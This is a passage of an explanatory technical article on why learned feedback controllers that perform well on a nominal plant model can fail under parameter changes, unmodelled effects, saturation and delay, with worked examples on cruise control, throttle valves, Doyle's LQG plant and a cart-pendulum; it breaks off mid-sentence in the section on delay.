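# Robustness of learned controllers: why success on one nominal model can mislead, and how to test for reliability

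## Controllers, plants and nominal models

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a machine into commands to it. The machine, which could be a motor, valve, vehicle or robot arm, is called the plant. For most of the history of control engineering, a person wrote the rule and chose its constants by hand. A learned controller gets its constants, which may number three or several million, from training or automatic tuning, on recorded data or in simulation. Much of this training uses a nominal model, which is one set of equations for the plant with one fixed value for each physical constant. The real machine has a somewhat different mass and more friction, and it does some things that the equations leave out. A controller that scores very well on the model can therefore perform badly on the machine.

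### The feedback loop

Cruise control in a car is a familiar example. A sensor measures the speed, a computer compares it with the speed the driver set, and the computer opens or closes the throttle according to the difference. The speed changes, the sensor measures it again, and the cycle repeats. Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, treat this loop of sensing, computation and actuation as the central concept of control. The usual rule for the throttle has two terms:

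u = k_p · e + k_i · ∫ e dt

Here u is the throttle opening, e is the tracking error (the set speed minus the measured speed), and the constants k_p and k_i are gains. The proportional term responds to the present error, and the integral term accumulates until the error is gone. This is a PI controller; a PID controller adds a term for how fast the error is changing. Fixing the throttle in advance, without measuring speed, would be open-loop control, and the car would slow down on every hill.

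*Cruise control* (Murray and Åström, 2019) gives figures for this example, using a 1,600 kg car travelling at 20 m/s and gains of 0.5 and 0.1. When the road slopes up at 4 degrees, the throttle goes from 0.17 to almost fully open. The speed drops by less than 1 m/s and is back at its set value after 20 seconds.

Unlike open-loop control of a well-behaved machine, feedback can also make errors grow if its corrections are too strong or too late, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. A closed loop is stable if bounded disturbances produce only bounded errors. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) defines stability in terms of the plant's state, the list of variables that describe it at a given moment. The controlled plant must stay at the target state if it starts there, and motions that start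 near that state must stay near it. If they also converge to it, the loop is asymptotically stable.

Stability is a yes-or-no property, so engineers grade stable loops with a cost, a single number that is lower for better behaviour. Martínez-Jiménez, Miller-Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Tune with Biased Gradients*, use a typical one for throttle valves, the motor-driven flaps that meter air into an engine:

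J = (1/2N) · Σ (e² + 0.01 · Δu²)

The sum is over the N samples of an experiment, and Δu is the command's deviation from its resting value. The cost function accounts only for what its designer included. On one of the valves tested, the controller with the lowest tracking error overshot its target by 29%, compared with 7% for the hand-tuned controller it was meant to improve on.

### How a controller is learned

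Automatic tuning keeps the PI or PID rule and searches for its gains. In the throttle-valve work, the search needs no model. Each iteration consists of two short experiments on the valve itself. First, the valve steps from one angle to another and back while the computer records the error. Then the computer feeds that error in as the new target. From the response, it estimates how changing each gain would affect the cost function, and it moves the gains in the direction that should lower it. Twenty iterations on one valve cut the root-mean-square tracking error from 7.25 to 6.71 degrees.

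Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. An algorithm lets the controller act, scores the result with a reward, and adjusts the controller to increase the total reward. Control engineers instead minimise a cost, which, as Vernade and colleagues point out, is a reward with its sign reversed. The controller must fail many times to learn, so most training happens in a simulator.

Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to train a small neural network to balance a pendulum on a motor-driven cart. The network takes the cart's position and velocity and the pendulum's angle and angular velocity as inputs, and its output sets the motor voltage. At each simulated step of 0.01 seconds, the controller received a reward of 1 if the cart was within 0.2 m of the centre of its track and the pendulum was within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees)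 of upright. If either condition failed, the episode ended and the algorithm changed the network's weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Training stopped once the controller lasted 1,950 steps.

In imitation learning, a person or an existing controller demonstrates the task, a computer records the sensor measurements and the commands that followed, and a training program fits a network to reproduce the commands. This requires neither a reward nor a model of the plant. But the recordings cover only the situations the demonstrator encountered. A slightly wrong command puts the machine in a slightly unfamiliar situation, where the next command is likely to be worse. *Physical AI* (2026) makes the general point that a closed loop amplifies any mismatch between training and use.

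### Performance as a function of the plant

Here π denotes the controller and φ the list of the plant's physical constants. Guha and Annaswamy (2020) use this notation in *MRAC-RL* to describe the usual procedure, in which a designer trains π on a model with nominal values φ₀, then runs it on a plant with different values φ. The cost depends on both π and φ, so we write it as J(π, φ).

Training searches for a π that makes J(π, φ₀) small. In nominal validation, an engineer runs the finished controller on the same model, which evaluates J at φ₀ again. The user will encounter many values of φ, such as those for a car with one passenger or five, valves from different batches, or a motor when it is new and after two years. The uncertainty set is the collection of plants over which the controller has to work. The user needs to know how J behaves over that set, for instance its worst value or its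 average. More simulations at φ₀ estimate J(π, φ₀) more precisely but give no information about J at nearby values of φ.

The cruise controller is simple enough to work this out by hand. Near 20 m/s the car of Murray and Åström behaves like a linear system with two constants, a ≈ 0.010 and b ≈ 1.32, and both shrink in proportion as the mass grows. After the road suddenly tilts, the speed error follows

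e″ + (a + b·k_p) · e′ + b·k_i · e = 0

starting from zero and growing at first by 0.68 m/s every second, the pull of gravity on a 4-degree slope. Take J to be the largest speed error. It comes to about 0.73 m/s at the nominal 1,600 kg, 0.57 at 1,200 kg and 0.88 at 2,000 kg. A nominal validation yields only the 0.73. In this case the curve is gentle and little is lost, but one has to compute the other points to find that out.

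Designers can also easily leave something out of φ. *Make sure that cruise controller designs are consistent throughout text*, an entry in the textbook's issue tracker, records a message to Åström about a figure meant to illustrate robustness. The figure showed the loop coping with masses from 1,000 to 3,000 kg, but only on a downhill slope of 1 degree. At 2 degrees the system stopped working, because the model car has no brakes and the controller could not slow it any further once the throttle had closed. The message calls the system "pretty brittle" and proposes an uphill slope and a narrower range of masses instead.

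### Wrong constants and missing effects

A model can differ from the plant in two ways. One is parameter uncertainty, where the equations are right but their constants are not known exactly, or vary from unit to unit and over time. The mass of a car is the standard example. Åström and Murray take a controller designed for a 1,600 kg car in fourth gear at 25 m/s and simulate it with masses up to 2,000 kg, in three gears and at speeds from 10 to 40 m/s. On a 3-degree hill, the largest speed error stays between 0.2 and 0.6 m/s across these cases.

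An unmodelled effect is behaviour that the equations cannot produce, whatever values the constants take. The simple car model turns throttle into torque instantly, while a real engine takes time to burn fuel and its computer takes time to calculate. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) list many more such effects in robots, including backlash in joints, parts that wear or warm up, and batteries whose voltage sags under load. They also warn that a controller trained in simulation may score well because it has learned to exploit the simulator's errors.

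A textbook example from Åström and Murray shows why the distinction matters. It compares two plants with a gain of 100. One responds with a single lag of 1 second, and the other has the same lag plus two more of 0.025 seconds each. Without feedback, their step responses are almost impossible to tell apart on a plot. With the simplest feedback, in which the command equals the error, the single-lag plant is stable and the other is unstable. Only a model that includes the extra lags can show this instability. Varying the gain in the single-lag model would not have exposed it, because with gain k the output obeys y′ = −(1 + k)·y + k·r, where r is the target, and settles for every positive k. The single-lag model's gain margin, which is the range of factors by which the gain can change before the loop goes unstable, therefore has no upper limit.

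Whether an error counts as parameter uncertainty or an unmodelled effect depends on the model. Xu and Tran trained one controller on a detailed model of their cart and pendulum and another on a simplified linear model that left out friction in the cart and the hinge. A wrong friction value is parameter uncertainty in the detailed model, but friction is an unmodelled effect in the linear one. Both controllers balanced the pendulum in simulation. The one trained on the linear model did so even when simulated on the detailed model, though the cart swung slightly past its 0.2 m limit. On the physical cart, that controller lost the pendulum or ran off the track in three of five runs and shook constantly in the other two. The controller trained on the detailed model kept the pendulum up even when someone tapped it. According to their sensitivity analysis, the neglected cart friction may be a main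 cause of the difference. The experiment clearly shows that such failures happen, but with one trained controller per model, it gives little indication of how often.

Robotics researchers call this kind of loss the sim-to-real gap, a term they use in two senses. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference between one controller's results in the two, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) also defines the gap for a particular policy, the reinforcement-learning word for a controller. This second sense is more useful for validation. A tolerant controller can have a small performance gap even if its simulator was crude. However, a small gap doesn't guarantee good performance, since a controller that fails equally in both environments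 has a gap of zero. The scoring can also be wrong. *Physical AI* describes a simulated insertion that counts as a success because the part reached the right depth, although it would not hold in a real fixture.

### Three sources of variation

Suppose a validation gives a tracking error of 6.7 degrees. Someone who repeats the work may get a different figure because the plant is a different unit, because training produced a different controller, or because results vary from run to run. All three kinds of variation occur with the throttle valves.

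Martínez-Jiménez and colleagues tuned two valves of the same part number, A and B, from the same starting gains. They compared several rules for changing the gains based on the estimated slope of the cost, including Gauss–Newton, the standard choice, and Adam, which is popular for training neural networks. They also ran the resulting controllers on a digital twin of each valve, a simulation fitted to measurements of that unit.

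| Tracking error in degrees (lower is better) | Valve A | Twin of A | Valve B | Twin of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned controller | 7.26 | 7.78 | 7.25 | 12.57 |
| Tuned with Gauss–Newton | 6.82 | 7.65 | 6.71 | 7.27 |
| Tuned with Adam | 6.73 | 7.56 | 7.46 | 6.68 |

Adam gave the best controller on valve A, but on valve B it gave one worse than the gains it started from. Anyone who had tested only valve A would have recommended the wrong method for valve B.

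The same training method can produce different controllers because training involves chance. In reinforcement learning, a random number called the training seed determines the network's initial weights and the actions it tries. The valve tuning has no seed, but noise in its experiments introduces chance in the same way. Even so, three Gauss–Newton tunings of valve B ended at nearly the same gains, and two Adam tunings drifted to the same poor gains. These are only two or three repeats, though, and neural-network training may vary more.

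Results vary between runs even when the controller and the plant stay the same. Ten repetitions of one experiment on valve A, with fixed gains, gave costs with a standard deviation of 19% of their mean. Static friction, not sensor noise, caused the variation. It lets the valve rest at the same angle under a range of motor commands, so each run started from a different hidden condition. In the same experiment, valve B's costs had a standard deviation of 5.7% of their mean. Using a wider sweep of angles reduced valve A's figure to 6.3%.

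Fifty runs of one controller on one valve give fifty samples of run-to-run variation, but only one sample of the training process and one of the plant. A confidence interval computed from these runs therefore applies only to that controller on that valve.

### Three questions for a validation

A test can address one of three questions, and much confusion comes from reading the answer to one as the answer to another.

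1. Does the controller work on the nominal model? Simulation at φ₀ settles this.
2. Does it work across the uncertainty set? This takes simulation or analysis over the whole range of constants and added effects.
3. Does it work on the real plant? This takes hardware.

A controller that succeeds on the nominal model may still fail elsewhere in the uncertainty set, because the value of J at one point does not determine its value at the others. Even success across the whole set does not guarantee success on the real plant, because the set contains only the effects that someone thought to include. For example, if a model omits the two 0.025-second lags, no sweep of its gain would reveal their effect.

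The twin of valve B ranked the controllers wrongly, even though its eleven constants were fitted to measurements of that valve and the controller tests varied its friction by 20%. It put the Adam controller first, ahead of the Gauss–Newton controller, but the Gauss–Newton controller did better on the real valve. The twin was also too pessimistic about the hand-tuned controller, predicting endless oscillation that did not occur on the hardware. The twin of valve A, built in the same way, ranked the controllers correctly, and the simulations alone would not have shown which twin to trust.

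## Why a controller that is best on its model can fail after a small parameter change

A 25% change in the car's mass changed the cruise controller's largest speed error by about a fifth. This low sensitivity is a property of that particular control loop, and optimising a controller on a model does not in general ensure it. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) gives an example in which the optimal controller for a simple plant can go unstable after an arbitrarily small change in the plant's gain. Reinforcement learning on the same plant finds nearly the same controller. Choosing the controller that scores best on a model also favours controllers whose scores the model's errors inflate.

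### Gain, phase and disk margins

A margin measures how far the plant can change before the loop becomes unstable. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, define margins by inserting a factor f between the controller and the plant, with f = 1 for the nominal model. Let L(jω) be the combined response of controller and plant to a sine wave of frequency ω. It is a complex number, whose size gives the amplification and whose angle gives the shift in timing. As f moves away from 1, a stable loop reaches the edge of instability when, at some frequency,

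1 + f · L(jω) = 0

At that point a sine wave goes once round the loop, comes back unchanged and sustains itself.

For the gain margin, f is a positive number g. The phase margin is the largest angle φ by which f can delay the sine wave, without changing its size, before the loop becomes unstable. An extra time delay τ delays the wave by an angle ωτ, so the phase margin shows how much time delay the loop can tolerate.

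Seiler and his coauthors analyze the loop L = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10). With an extra gain g, its stability depends on the roots of s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10 + 25g. A cubic like this is stable when 10 · 10 > 10 + 25g, so the loop stays stable as g increases from 1 until it reaches 3.6. The phase margin is 29.1° at 1.78 radians per second, which corresponds to an extra delay of about 0.29 seconds.

Real plants differ from their models in gain and phase at the same time. The disk margin covers this case by using a complex factor f, which multiplies the loop transfer function and can change both. The symmetric disk margin is the largest m for which the loop is stable for every f inside the disk whose diameter runs along the real axis from 1/m to m. For the loop above, it is 1.59. The loop is destabilised by f = 1.128 − 0.483j, which means 23% more gain together with 23° of lag, although either change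 alone would have left it stable.

Seiler and colleagues also show a loop that tolerates 45° of phase lag alone, or any gain factor from 0.2 to 2.1 alone, but becomes unstable when small changes in both are combined. Controllers designed by hand rarely had enough adjustable constants to produce this weakness. An optimiser searching a rich class of controllers can improve both the gain and phase margins while making the loop less tolerant of combined changes, so the disk margin is also worth computing for a learned controller.

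### Optimal control with and without full measurement

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is the controller that minimizes the average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu for a linear plant. Here x is the plant's state, u is the command, and the matrices Q and R set how heavily each one counts. The controller sets u = −Kx, where the gain matrix K comes from solving a standard equation based on the model. LQR requires sensors for every state variable.

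In continuous time the LQR loop satisfies |1 + L(jω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency, so L is always at least 1 away from the point −1. A gain factor g can destabilise the loop only if L = −1/g at some frequency. That point is |1 − 1/g| away from −1, which is less than 1 for every g above ½, so L can't reach it. Similarly, a phase lag φ can destabilise the loop only if L passes through a point 2 sin(φ/2) away from −1, and that distance is less than 1 for any lag below 60°. The loop therefore stays stable under any gain factor above ½ or any lag below 60°, a classical guarantee restated in *Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators* (2023).

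Digital controllers work in discrete time, where the guarantee is weaker. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives a discrete-time LQR example in which the tolerable increase in gain approaches zero as the penalty on control effort approaches zero.

Most machines do not have a sensor for every state variable. An encoder measures a joint's angle, for example, but the controller has to infer its velocity. The linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller adds a Kalman filter to estimate the state. The filter runs a copy of the model alongside the plant, compares the predicted measurement with the real one, and corrects its estimate by a filter gain times the difference. The regulator then acts on the estimate. Together they minimise the average cost when random noise disturbs the plant and the sensor. Doyle's "Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators"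 shows that this controller has no guaranteed stability margins.

Doyle's plant has two states, one command and one measurement, and without feedback any error in it grows. Let q be the weight on the state in the cost and w the intensity of the process noise, the random disturbance that pushes on the plant. The regulator gain is then c = 2 + √(4 + q) and the filter gain is d = 2 + √(4 + w). If the real plant's gain is g times the model's, the loop can be stable only when

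1 − (c + d − 4)/(2cd) < g < 1 + 1/(cd)

The product cd appears because the filter predicts the effect of each command as if g were 1. Its prediction is off by g − 1 times the command. The filter gain and then the regulator gain multiply this error, and the loop feeds the result back to the plant. With q and w both 1,000, cd is about 1,135 and the upper limit on g is 1.0009. Even with q and w close to zero, the range for g is only 0.875 to 1.0625.

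The instability can also be slow. With q and w at 1,000, solving for the roots of the loop shows that an error doubles about every 10 seconds when the gain is 1% too high, and takes nearly six minutes to double when the gain is 0.1% too high. A test of a few seconds could easily look normal in both cases.

### Reinforcement learning on Doyle's plant

*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) tests whether a learning method has the same problem on this plant, converted to discrete time with 0.1-second steps. The controller was a small dynamic system with two internal states and four adjustable numbers, and its structure did not use the plant's equations. The search started from 30,000 random settings of the four numbers, took 100 steps toward higher reward from each, and kept the best result.

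| Controller | Cost | Gain factors tolerated | Lag tolerated | Disk margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal LQG | 137,300 | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.070° | 1.0007 |
| Learned | 148,800 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 | 0.331° | 1.009 |

The optimal (LQG) controller becomes unstable if the plant's gain rises by 0.07%. The learned controller does 8.3% worse on the LQG objective but stays stable until the gain rises by 1.1%. That margin is about fifteen times as large, but still far smaller than the expected difference between two motors of the same type. The search converges to the LQG controller if it runs long enough, so further training would probably remove the extra margin.

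A real learning algorithm estimates the reward and its slope from many noisy simulations. To save time, Venkataraman and Seiler instead calculated both exactly from the plant's equations. Their controller was therefore "model-free" only in its structure. Unlimited simulation data would give the same values, so a shortage of data cannot explain the fragility.

The second plant was a simplified flexible aircraft, with a slow rigid motion and a lightly damped vibration ten times as fast. The optimal LQG controller had a disk margin of 1.0091. In 25 independent trainings, a simpler learned controller reached costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085, against an optimum of 0.0072. Its disk margins ranged from 1.0131 to 1.31, so the gain increase it could tolerate ranged from about 1% to 31%, depending on the training run. The costs differed by at most 13%, so someone who saw only the costs would have had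 little reason to suspect this difference in robustness.

### Why added noise does not help here

On Doyle's plant, training with stronger random disturbances makes the controller less tolerant of a wrong model, although it seems an obvious remedy. Venkataraman and Seiler report that the margins shrink as the process noise grows. This follows from the formula above, since a larger w raises the filter gain d, which brings the upper limit 1 + 1/(cd) closer to 1.

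Process noise is equally strong whatever the controller does, and the best response to more of it is to correct faster and harder. But a wrong plant gain multiplies the controller's own commands, so harder corrections lead to larger errors. *Learning Robust Controllers for Linear Quadratic Systems with Multiplicative Noise* (Gravell, Mohajerin Esfahani and Summers, 2019) therefore uses noise that multiplies the plant's dynamics to represent uncertainty about the plant.

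Robustness also depends on where the filter design assumes the noise enters. In Doyle's example, one noise signal drives both states. If the designer instead designs the filter as if strong noise entered at the plant's input, the LQG margins can approach those of LQR, provided that the plant does not initially respond in the wrong direction. This method, called loop transfer recovery, sacrifices some performance under the actual noise.

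To remedy this, Venkataraman and Seiler multiplied the command during training by 1 + δ, with δ drawn uniformly between −b and b. They ran training 20 times at each of five values of b from 0 to 0.4. As b increased, the disk margin grew on both Doyle's plant and the flexible aircraft, but performance on the nominal plant got worse. A designer can use b to choose how much nominal performance to give up for a larger margin.

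Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* why averaging over plants has this effect. An unstable loop has infinite long-run cost, so a controller that fails to stabilise some part of the sampled range, however small, has infinite average cost, and the optimiser has to reject it. But practical training uses finite episodes, in which an unstable loop gets a finite penalty. If the error doubles only every six minutes, a ten-second episode would contain almost no penalty.

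Changing the cost function can also help. In Doyle's example, a smaller weight on the state widens the margins. It is easy to change the weight in the wrong direction, because many engineers would expect a heavier penalty on errors to make a controller safer. Randomising the gain during training, a simple form of domain randomisation, targets the problem more directly.

### How common the problem is

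Doyle's plant is artificial, and Lee and his coauthors say the same of their own version of it. Their contribution is to show that the difficulty doesn't depend on the learning method. They consider any algorithm that takes N recorded experiments on a plant and returns a stabilising linear controller. Once N is large enough, the average excess cost over the optimum, for the worst plant near the nominal one, is at least

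¼ · H / (F · N)

when a single constant of the plant is unknown. F measures how much one experiment reveals about that constant. H measures how sharply the cost rises when someone designs the controller for a slightly wrong value. In their version of Doyle's plant, H grows as σ^(−3/2), where σ is both the penalty on control effort and the amount of sensor noise. If σ falls by a factor of 100, the bound on the number of experiments rises by a factor of 1,000. Meanwhile the optimal cost approaches a constant, so a good score on the model gives no warning. Better sensors make the problem worse, because they allow more aggressive control.

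A plant that is stable without a controller can show the same growth in H. Giving a network the history of past measurements, a common response to missing sensors, doesn't avoid the bound, because the bound holds for every algorithm of this kind.

This pattern appears in at least one serious application. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) compares LQG-optimal controllers with the hand-tuned controller in use at the LIGO observatory on two measures of performance. Every LQG controller that beat the hand-tuned one on both measures had a poor phase margin. The margins got worse as the design put more weight on the distance at which the detector could register merging neutron stars. Limiting the peak response of the closed loop (an H-infinity bound) improved the margins.

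### Optimisation bias

In Doyle's example, the model can be exactly right and the controller optimal, and problems start only when the plant changes. Optimisation bias, by contrast, arises when someone uses a model that is already somewhat wrong to choose among many controllers.

Suppose 100 controllers perform equally well on the real plant, but each one's simulated score is off by a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 unit. An engineer simulates them all and picks the one with the highest score. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, that score is on average 2.5 units above the controller's true performance, so the engineer expects it to beat the others when it is only as good as they are. The average excess would be 1.5 units with 10 candidates and 3.2 with 1,000.

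Rerunning the winning controller's simulation corrects only the part of its overestimated performance that came from random noise in the runs. If the overestimate came from an error in the model, such as too little friction that this controller benefits from, every new run on the same model repeats it.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimisation bias. They treat the plant's constants as random draws from a distribution. Write R(π) for the true average reward of controller π over that distribution and R̂(π) for its average over n sampled plants. The bias is

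b = E[max R̂(π)] − max R(π)

where each maximum runs over all controllers and E is the average over possible samples. It is never negative. Whatever sample one draws, the best score in it is at least as high as the score of the truly best controller. Averaged over samples, that controller's score equals its true reward, so the average best score cannot be lower. The bias also shrinks, or at least does not grow, as n increases. A nominal model is the case n = 1.

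In one example, a catapult's passenger wants to fly as low as possible but does not know whether the catapult is on Mars or Venus. Tuning the spring on 30 random draws of the planet still gave a height bias of about 0.9 m.

The proof assumes that the sampled plants come from the same distribution as the real one. A simulator that leaves out an effect breaks this assumption and can then overestimate or underestimate a controller's performance. The digital twin of valve B, for example, underestimated the hand-tuned controller. The calculation for the 100 controllers is also idealised. Training compares thousands of similar controllers whose errors are correlated, which lowers the effective number of candidates. However, a training algorithm also changes the controller step by step to increase the simulated reward, rather than only choosing from a fixed list, and some of these changes may increase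 the reward only in the simulator.

Muratore and his coauthors tested controllers on two laboratory machines: a plate that tilts to keep a ball at its centre, and a pendulum on a cart. They used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train neural networks on one nominal model with the manufacturer's constants. These networks solved both tasks in simulation, but on the hardware they failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and in all 10 with the pendulum. Networks trained on many randomised models succeeded in most trials.

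Changing one constant at a time in simulation gave some idea of the cause. The nominally trained networks lost performance sooner than the others when the ball's mass, the viscous friction or the delay changed, while changing the radius of a motor gear made little difference to any of them. Muratore and colleagues suspect that the cause was friction in the ball experiment and, in the pendulum experiment, a worn plastic gear that their model did not include. The trials show a large loss of performance from simulation to hardware, but they cannot separate optimisation bias from the kind of sensitivity that Doyle described, because both would look the same in these results.

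### Controllers with wide margins

Most feedback loops are far less fragile than Doyle's, and one of the main reasons to use feedback is to reduce the effect of an uncertain plant. The closed-loop response from target to output is T = L/(1 + L), where L is the loop gain. A small relative change in the plant changes T by S times as much, where S = 1/(1 + L) is the sensitivity. At a frequency where L = 99, S is 0.01, so a 10% error in the plant changes the response by about 0.1%. Where L = −0.9, S is 10, and a gain increase of about 11% brings L to −1, which puts the loop on the edge of instability. The same loop can be very insensitive to plant changes at low frequencies and fragile at higher ones.

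The equation for the cruise controller's speed error is stable for every positive value of b, the constant that multiplies the throttle, so in that model no increase in the plant's gain can destabilise the system. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) presents an LQR controller for wing rock, a rolling oscillation of aircraft. This controller has the full guarantee at each input, which means it tolerates any gain factor above ½ and has a phase margin of 60°. A backstepping controller had equally large margins on this plant, but no guarantee of keeping them at other flight conditions. A controller without a guarantee is therefore not necessarily fragile.

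*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) gives a positive result for LQG itself when the optimal controller is designed as if a fitted model were exact. If the model error is below a certain threshold, the loop is stable and the excess cost grows at most with the square of the error. This is compatible with Doyle's result because the threshold and the constant multiplying the squared error both depend on the plant and the costs. The threshold is tiny for Doyle's plant, though it may be easy to meet for a benign one.

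### Telling which case applies

The easiest test is to multiply the controller's command by a factor g in the simulator and rerun it with g further above and below 1 until the loop becomes unstable. If the loop is linear, or has a good linear approximation near its operating point, the eigenvalues of the closed loop give the limits exactly. For a neural network, the limits may differ between operating points, so the test must cover several of them. Adding delay to the command in small steps gives the corresponding limit on delay. Because an unstable loop can diverge slowly, the runs should be long and checked for errors that are still growing at the end, even small ones.

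Whether the resulting range is wide enough depends on how much the plant can vary. If motors of one type differ in gain by 10%, a controller that works only from 0.98 to 1.0007 is useless for them, however well it performs on the nominal model, while a range of 0.5 to 3 is more than sufficient. A general rule such as 45° of phase margin is not enough, because the margin a loop needs also depends on how fast it reacts. Seiler and colleagues show measured responses of many hard disk drives that agree with a simple model at low frequencies but spread out widely above a certain frequency. A loop that reacts faster than that frequency needs larger margins than one that stays below it. For a machine with several motors, changing one channel at a time can also overstate robustness, since all the channels may be off at once.

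A narrow margin is more likely when the plant is unstable, when no sensor measures important states, when the penalty on control effort is very small, or when the plant first moves the wrong way after a command. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) warn that an LQG controller may work very well at a plant gain of 1 but be unstable at 0.9 or 1.1. They advise using the time saved by automatic design to check the result.

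Detecting optimisation bias requires a different test, because a controller can have wide margins and still score highly because of a flaw in the simulator. One can rescore the best ten or so candidates on models not used in training or selection, preferably in a simulator with different friction and contact equations. If the winner's score drops much more than the others', its lead probably came from the first simulator. *Robot Learning From Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2022) describes a further check for cases where some hardware results exist, which is to correlate the simulated and real scores of the same controllers. A correlation near 1 means that the simulator ranks controllers usefully, even if its absolute scores are off, while one near 0 suggests that training has exploited the simulator's errors.

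## How friction, backlash, saturation and delay change the result

In a linear loop, doubling the starting error doubles every later error, so a margin computed near the target holds everywhere. Real machines have limits, gaps and sticking contacts, whose effects depend on amplitude. A loop with wide linear margins may therefore recover from small errors but diverge from large ones, or recover from large errors and then oscillate around the target indefinitely. Delays, slow motors and flexible parts can cause trouble even in a linear loop because they add lag that a simple model leaves out.

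### Saturation

Every actuator has a maximum output. When the controller commands more than that, the actuator stays at its limit and small changes in the measurement no longer affect its output, so the system effectively runs without feedback.

On a plant that is stable by itself, the usual symptom of saturation is overshoot. Suppose a car on cruise control slows down on a steep hill even with the throttle fully open. The controller's integral term keeps accumulating the speed error. When the road levels out, the accumulated sum holds the throttle open, and the car has to exceed its set speed for a while before the sum comes back down. Engineers call this integrator windup, and they prevent it by stopping the accumulation while the actuator is at its limit.

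On an unstable plant, saturation can cause the controller to lose the machine altogether. A plant with one state variable is enough to show this:

dx/dt = a·x + u, with u = −2x limited to between −1 and 1

Without the limit, dx/dt = (a − 2)·x. The error shrinks at a rate of 1 per second if a = 1 and 0.8 per second if a = 1.2, so the linear loop is stable in both cases.

The limit takes effect once x is more than 0.5 from zero. Above 0.5, the command stays at −1, so dx/dt = a·x − 1, which is negative only while x is below 1/a. Above 1/a, the plant's growth exceeds the largest possible correction, and x increases without bound. This boundary is 1 for a = 1 and 0.833 for a = 1.2, so a start at x = 0.9 returns to zero in the first case but diverges in the second.

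| | a = 1 | a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error near zero | shrinks as e^(−t) | shrinks as e^(−0.8t) |
| Boundary, 1/a | 1 | 0.833 |
| Path from x = 0.9 | 1 − 0.1·e^t at first | 0.833 + 0.067·e^(1.2t) |
| Outcome | back to 0.5 after 1.6 s, then to zero | past 2 after 2.4 s, and growing |

A better controller would not help, because at x = 0.9 with a = 1.2, x keeps growing even under the full command of −1. The boundary therefore depends only on the plant and the actuator. Raising the gain from 2 to 20 makes errors near zero shrink much faster but does not move the boundary.

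Whether a test reveals the problem depends on where the runs start. If an engineer draws starts uniformly between −0.8 and 0.8, every run succeeds on both plants. If the range is −0.9 to 0.9, about 7% of runs fail for a = 1.2 and none fail for a = 1. A steady push, modeled as a constant d added to the right-hand side, can also make the controller fail. The controller can hold x only if d is smaller than 1 − a/2, which is 0.5 for a = 1 and 0.4 for a = 1.2. A stronger push drives x away even if x starts at zero.

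*Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003) lists as a basic fact of control that loops with unstable components are only locally stable. One of Stein's examples is the Gripen, an unstable fighter aircraft. A prototype crashed on landing in 1989, and Stein attributes the crash partly to its control system.

### The region of attraction

The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop returns to its target. In the example, it is the interval from −1/a to 1/a. A pendulum on a cart has four state variables and no such simple formula for the region, so Xu and Tran estimated it by simulation for their two neural controllers, one trained on a simplified linear model and the other on a detailed one. The motor accepts at most 10 volts in either direction so, as in the example, no controller can recover the pendulum from some starting states.

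They first drew 5,000 starts with cart positions up to 0.2 m from the centre, pendulum angles up to 0.2 radians, cart speeds up to 10 m/s and pendulum speeds up to 10 radians per second. A start counted as stable if, in a 40-second simulation, the cart stayed within 0.2 m of the centre and the pendulum was within 0.05 radians of upright during the last second. Then they sampled more starts around the stable ones, in steadily larger neighbourhoods, until they had 80,979.

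| Controller trained on | Simulated on | Stable starts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Linear model | 33% |
| Linear model | Detailed model | 20% |
| Detailed model | Detailed model | 57% |

These percentages depend on the sampling method, so they don't measure shares of the box. Later samples cluster around earlier successes, and recovery is hopeless from much of the box because a cart moving at 10 m/s would cross the whole permitted 0.4 m in 0.04 seconds. The order of the three percentages is more informative, but it could also depend on which successes the later sampling started from. Xu and Tran note that they sampled the area near upright too thinly and assume that it is stable because the states around it are.

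The hardware runs give a more direct comparison. The controller from the linear model failed in three of its five runs, even though nobody touched the apparatus. In the first run the pendulum fell within 5 seconds, and in the second the cart left the track after about 4 seconds. In the fifth the pendulum seemed well balanced for 15 seconds, but then the cart drifted further from the centre and fell off the track at almost 30 seconds. A 15-second test would probably have counted this run as a success. In the other two runs the pendulum stayed up for more than 40 seconds, though the cart shook. The controller from the detailed model recovered even from taps that tilted the pendulum by about 14 degrees, more than the 11 degrees allowed in training, though it recovered more slowly from clockwise taps.

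Xu and Tran came to suspect the omitted cart friction through a sensitivity analysis, in which friction ranks fifth of twelve constants with the controller from the linear model and ninth with the other controller. The constants they list suggest that the omission was large. The motor brakes the cart with about 7.7 newtons for each metre per second of speed, and friction adds 5.4, so the linear model left out about 40% of the drag.

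But cart friction cannot be the whole explanation, because the controller from the linear model worked despite it in the detailed simulation when the pendulum started near upright. Sensor noise, delay, static friction or something else missing from both models probably contributed to the failures on the hardware. The smaller region of attraction would have reduced the tolerance for such effects. Five runs each are too few to separate these causes.

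### Delay

Measuring, communicating and computing all take time, so each command responds to an error that the plant had a moment ago. If the plant in the example receives u = −2x from τ seconds earlier, the loop reaches the edge of instability at

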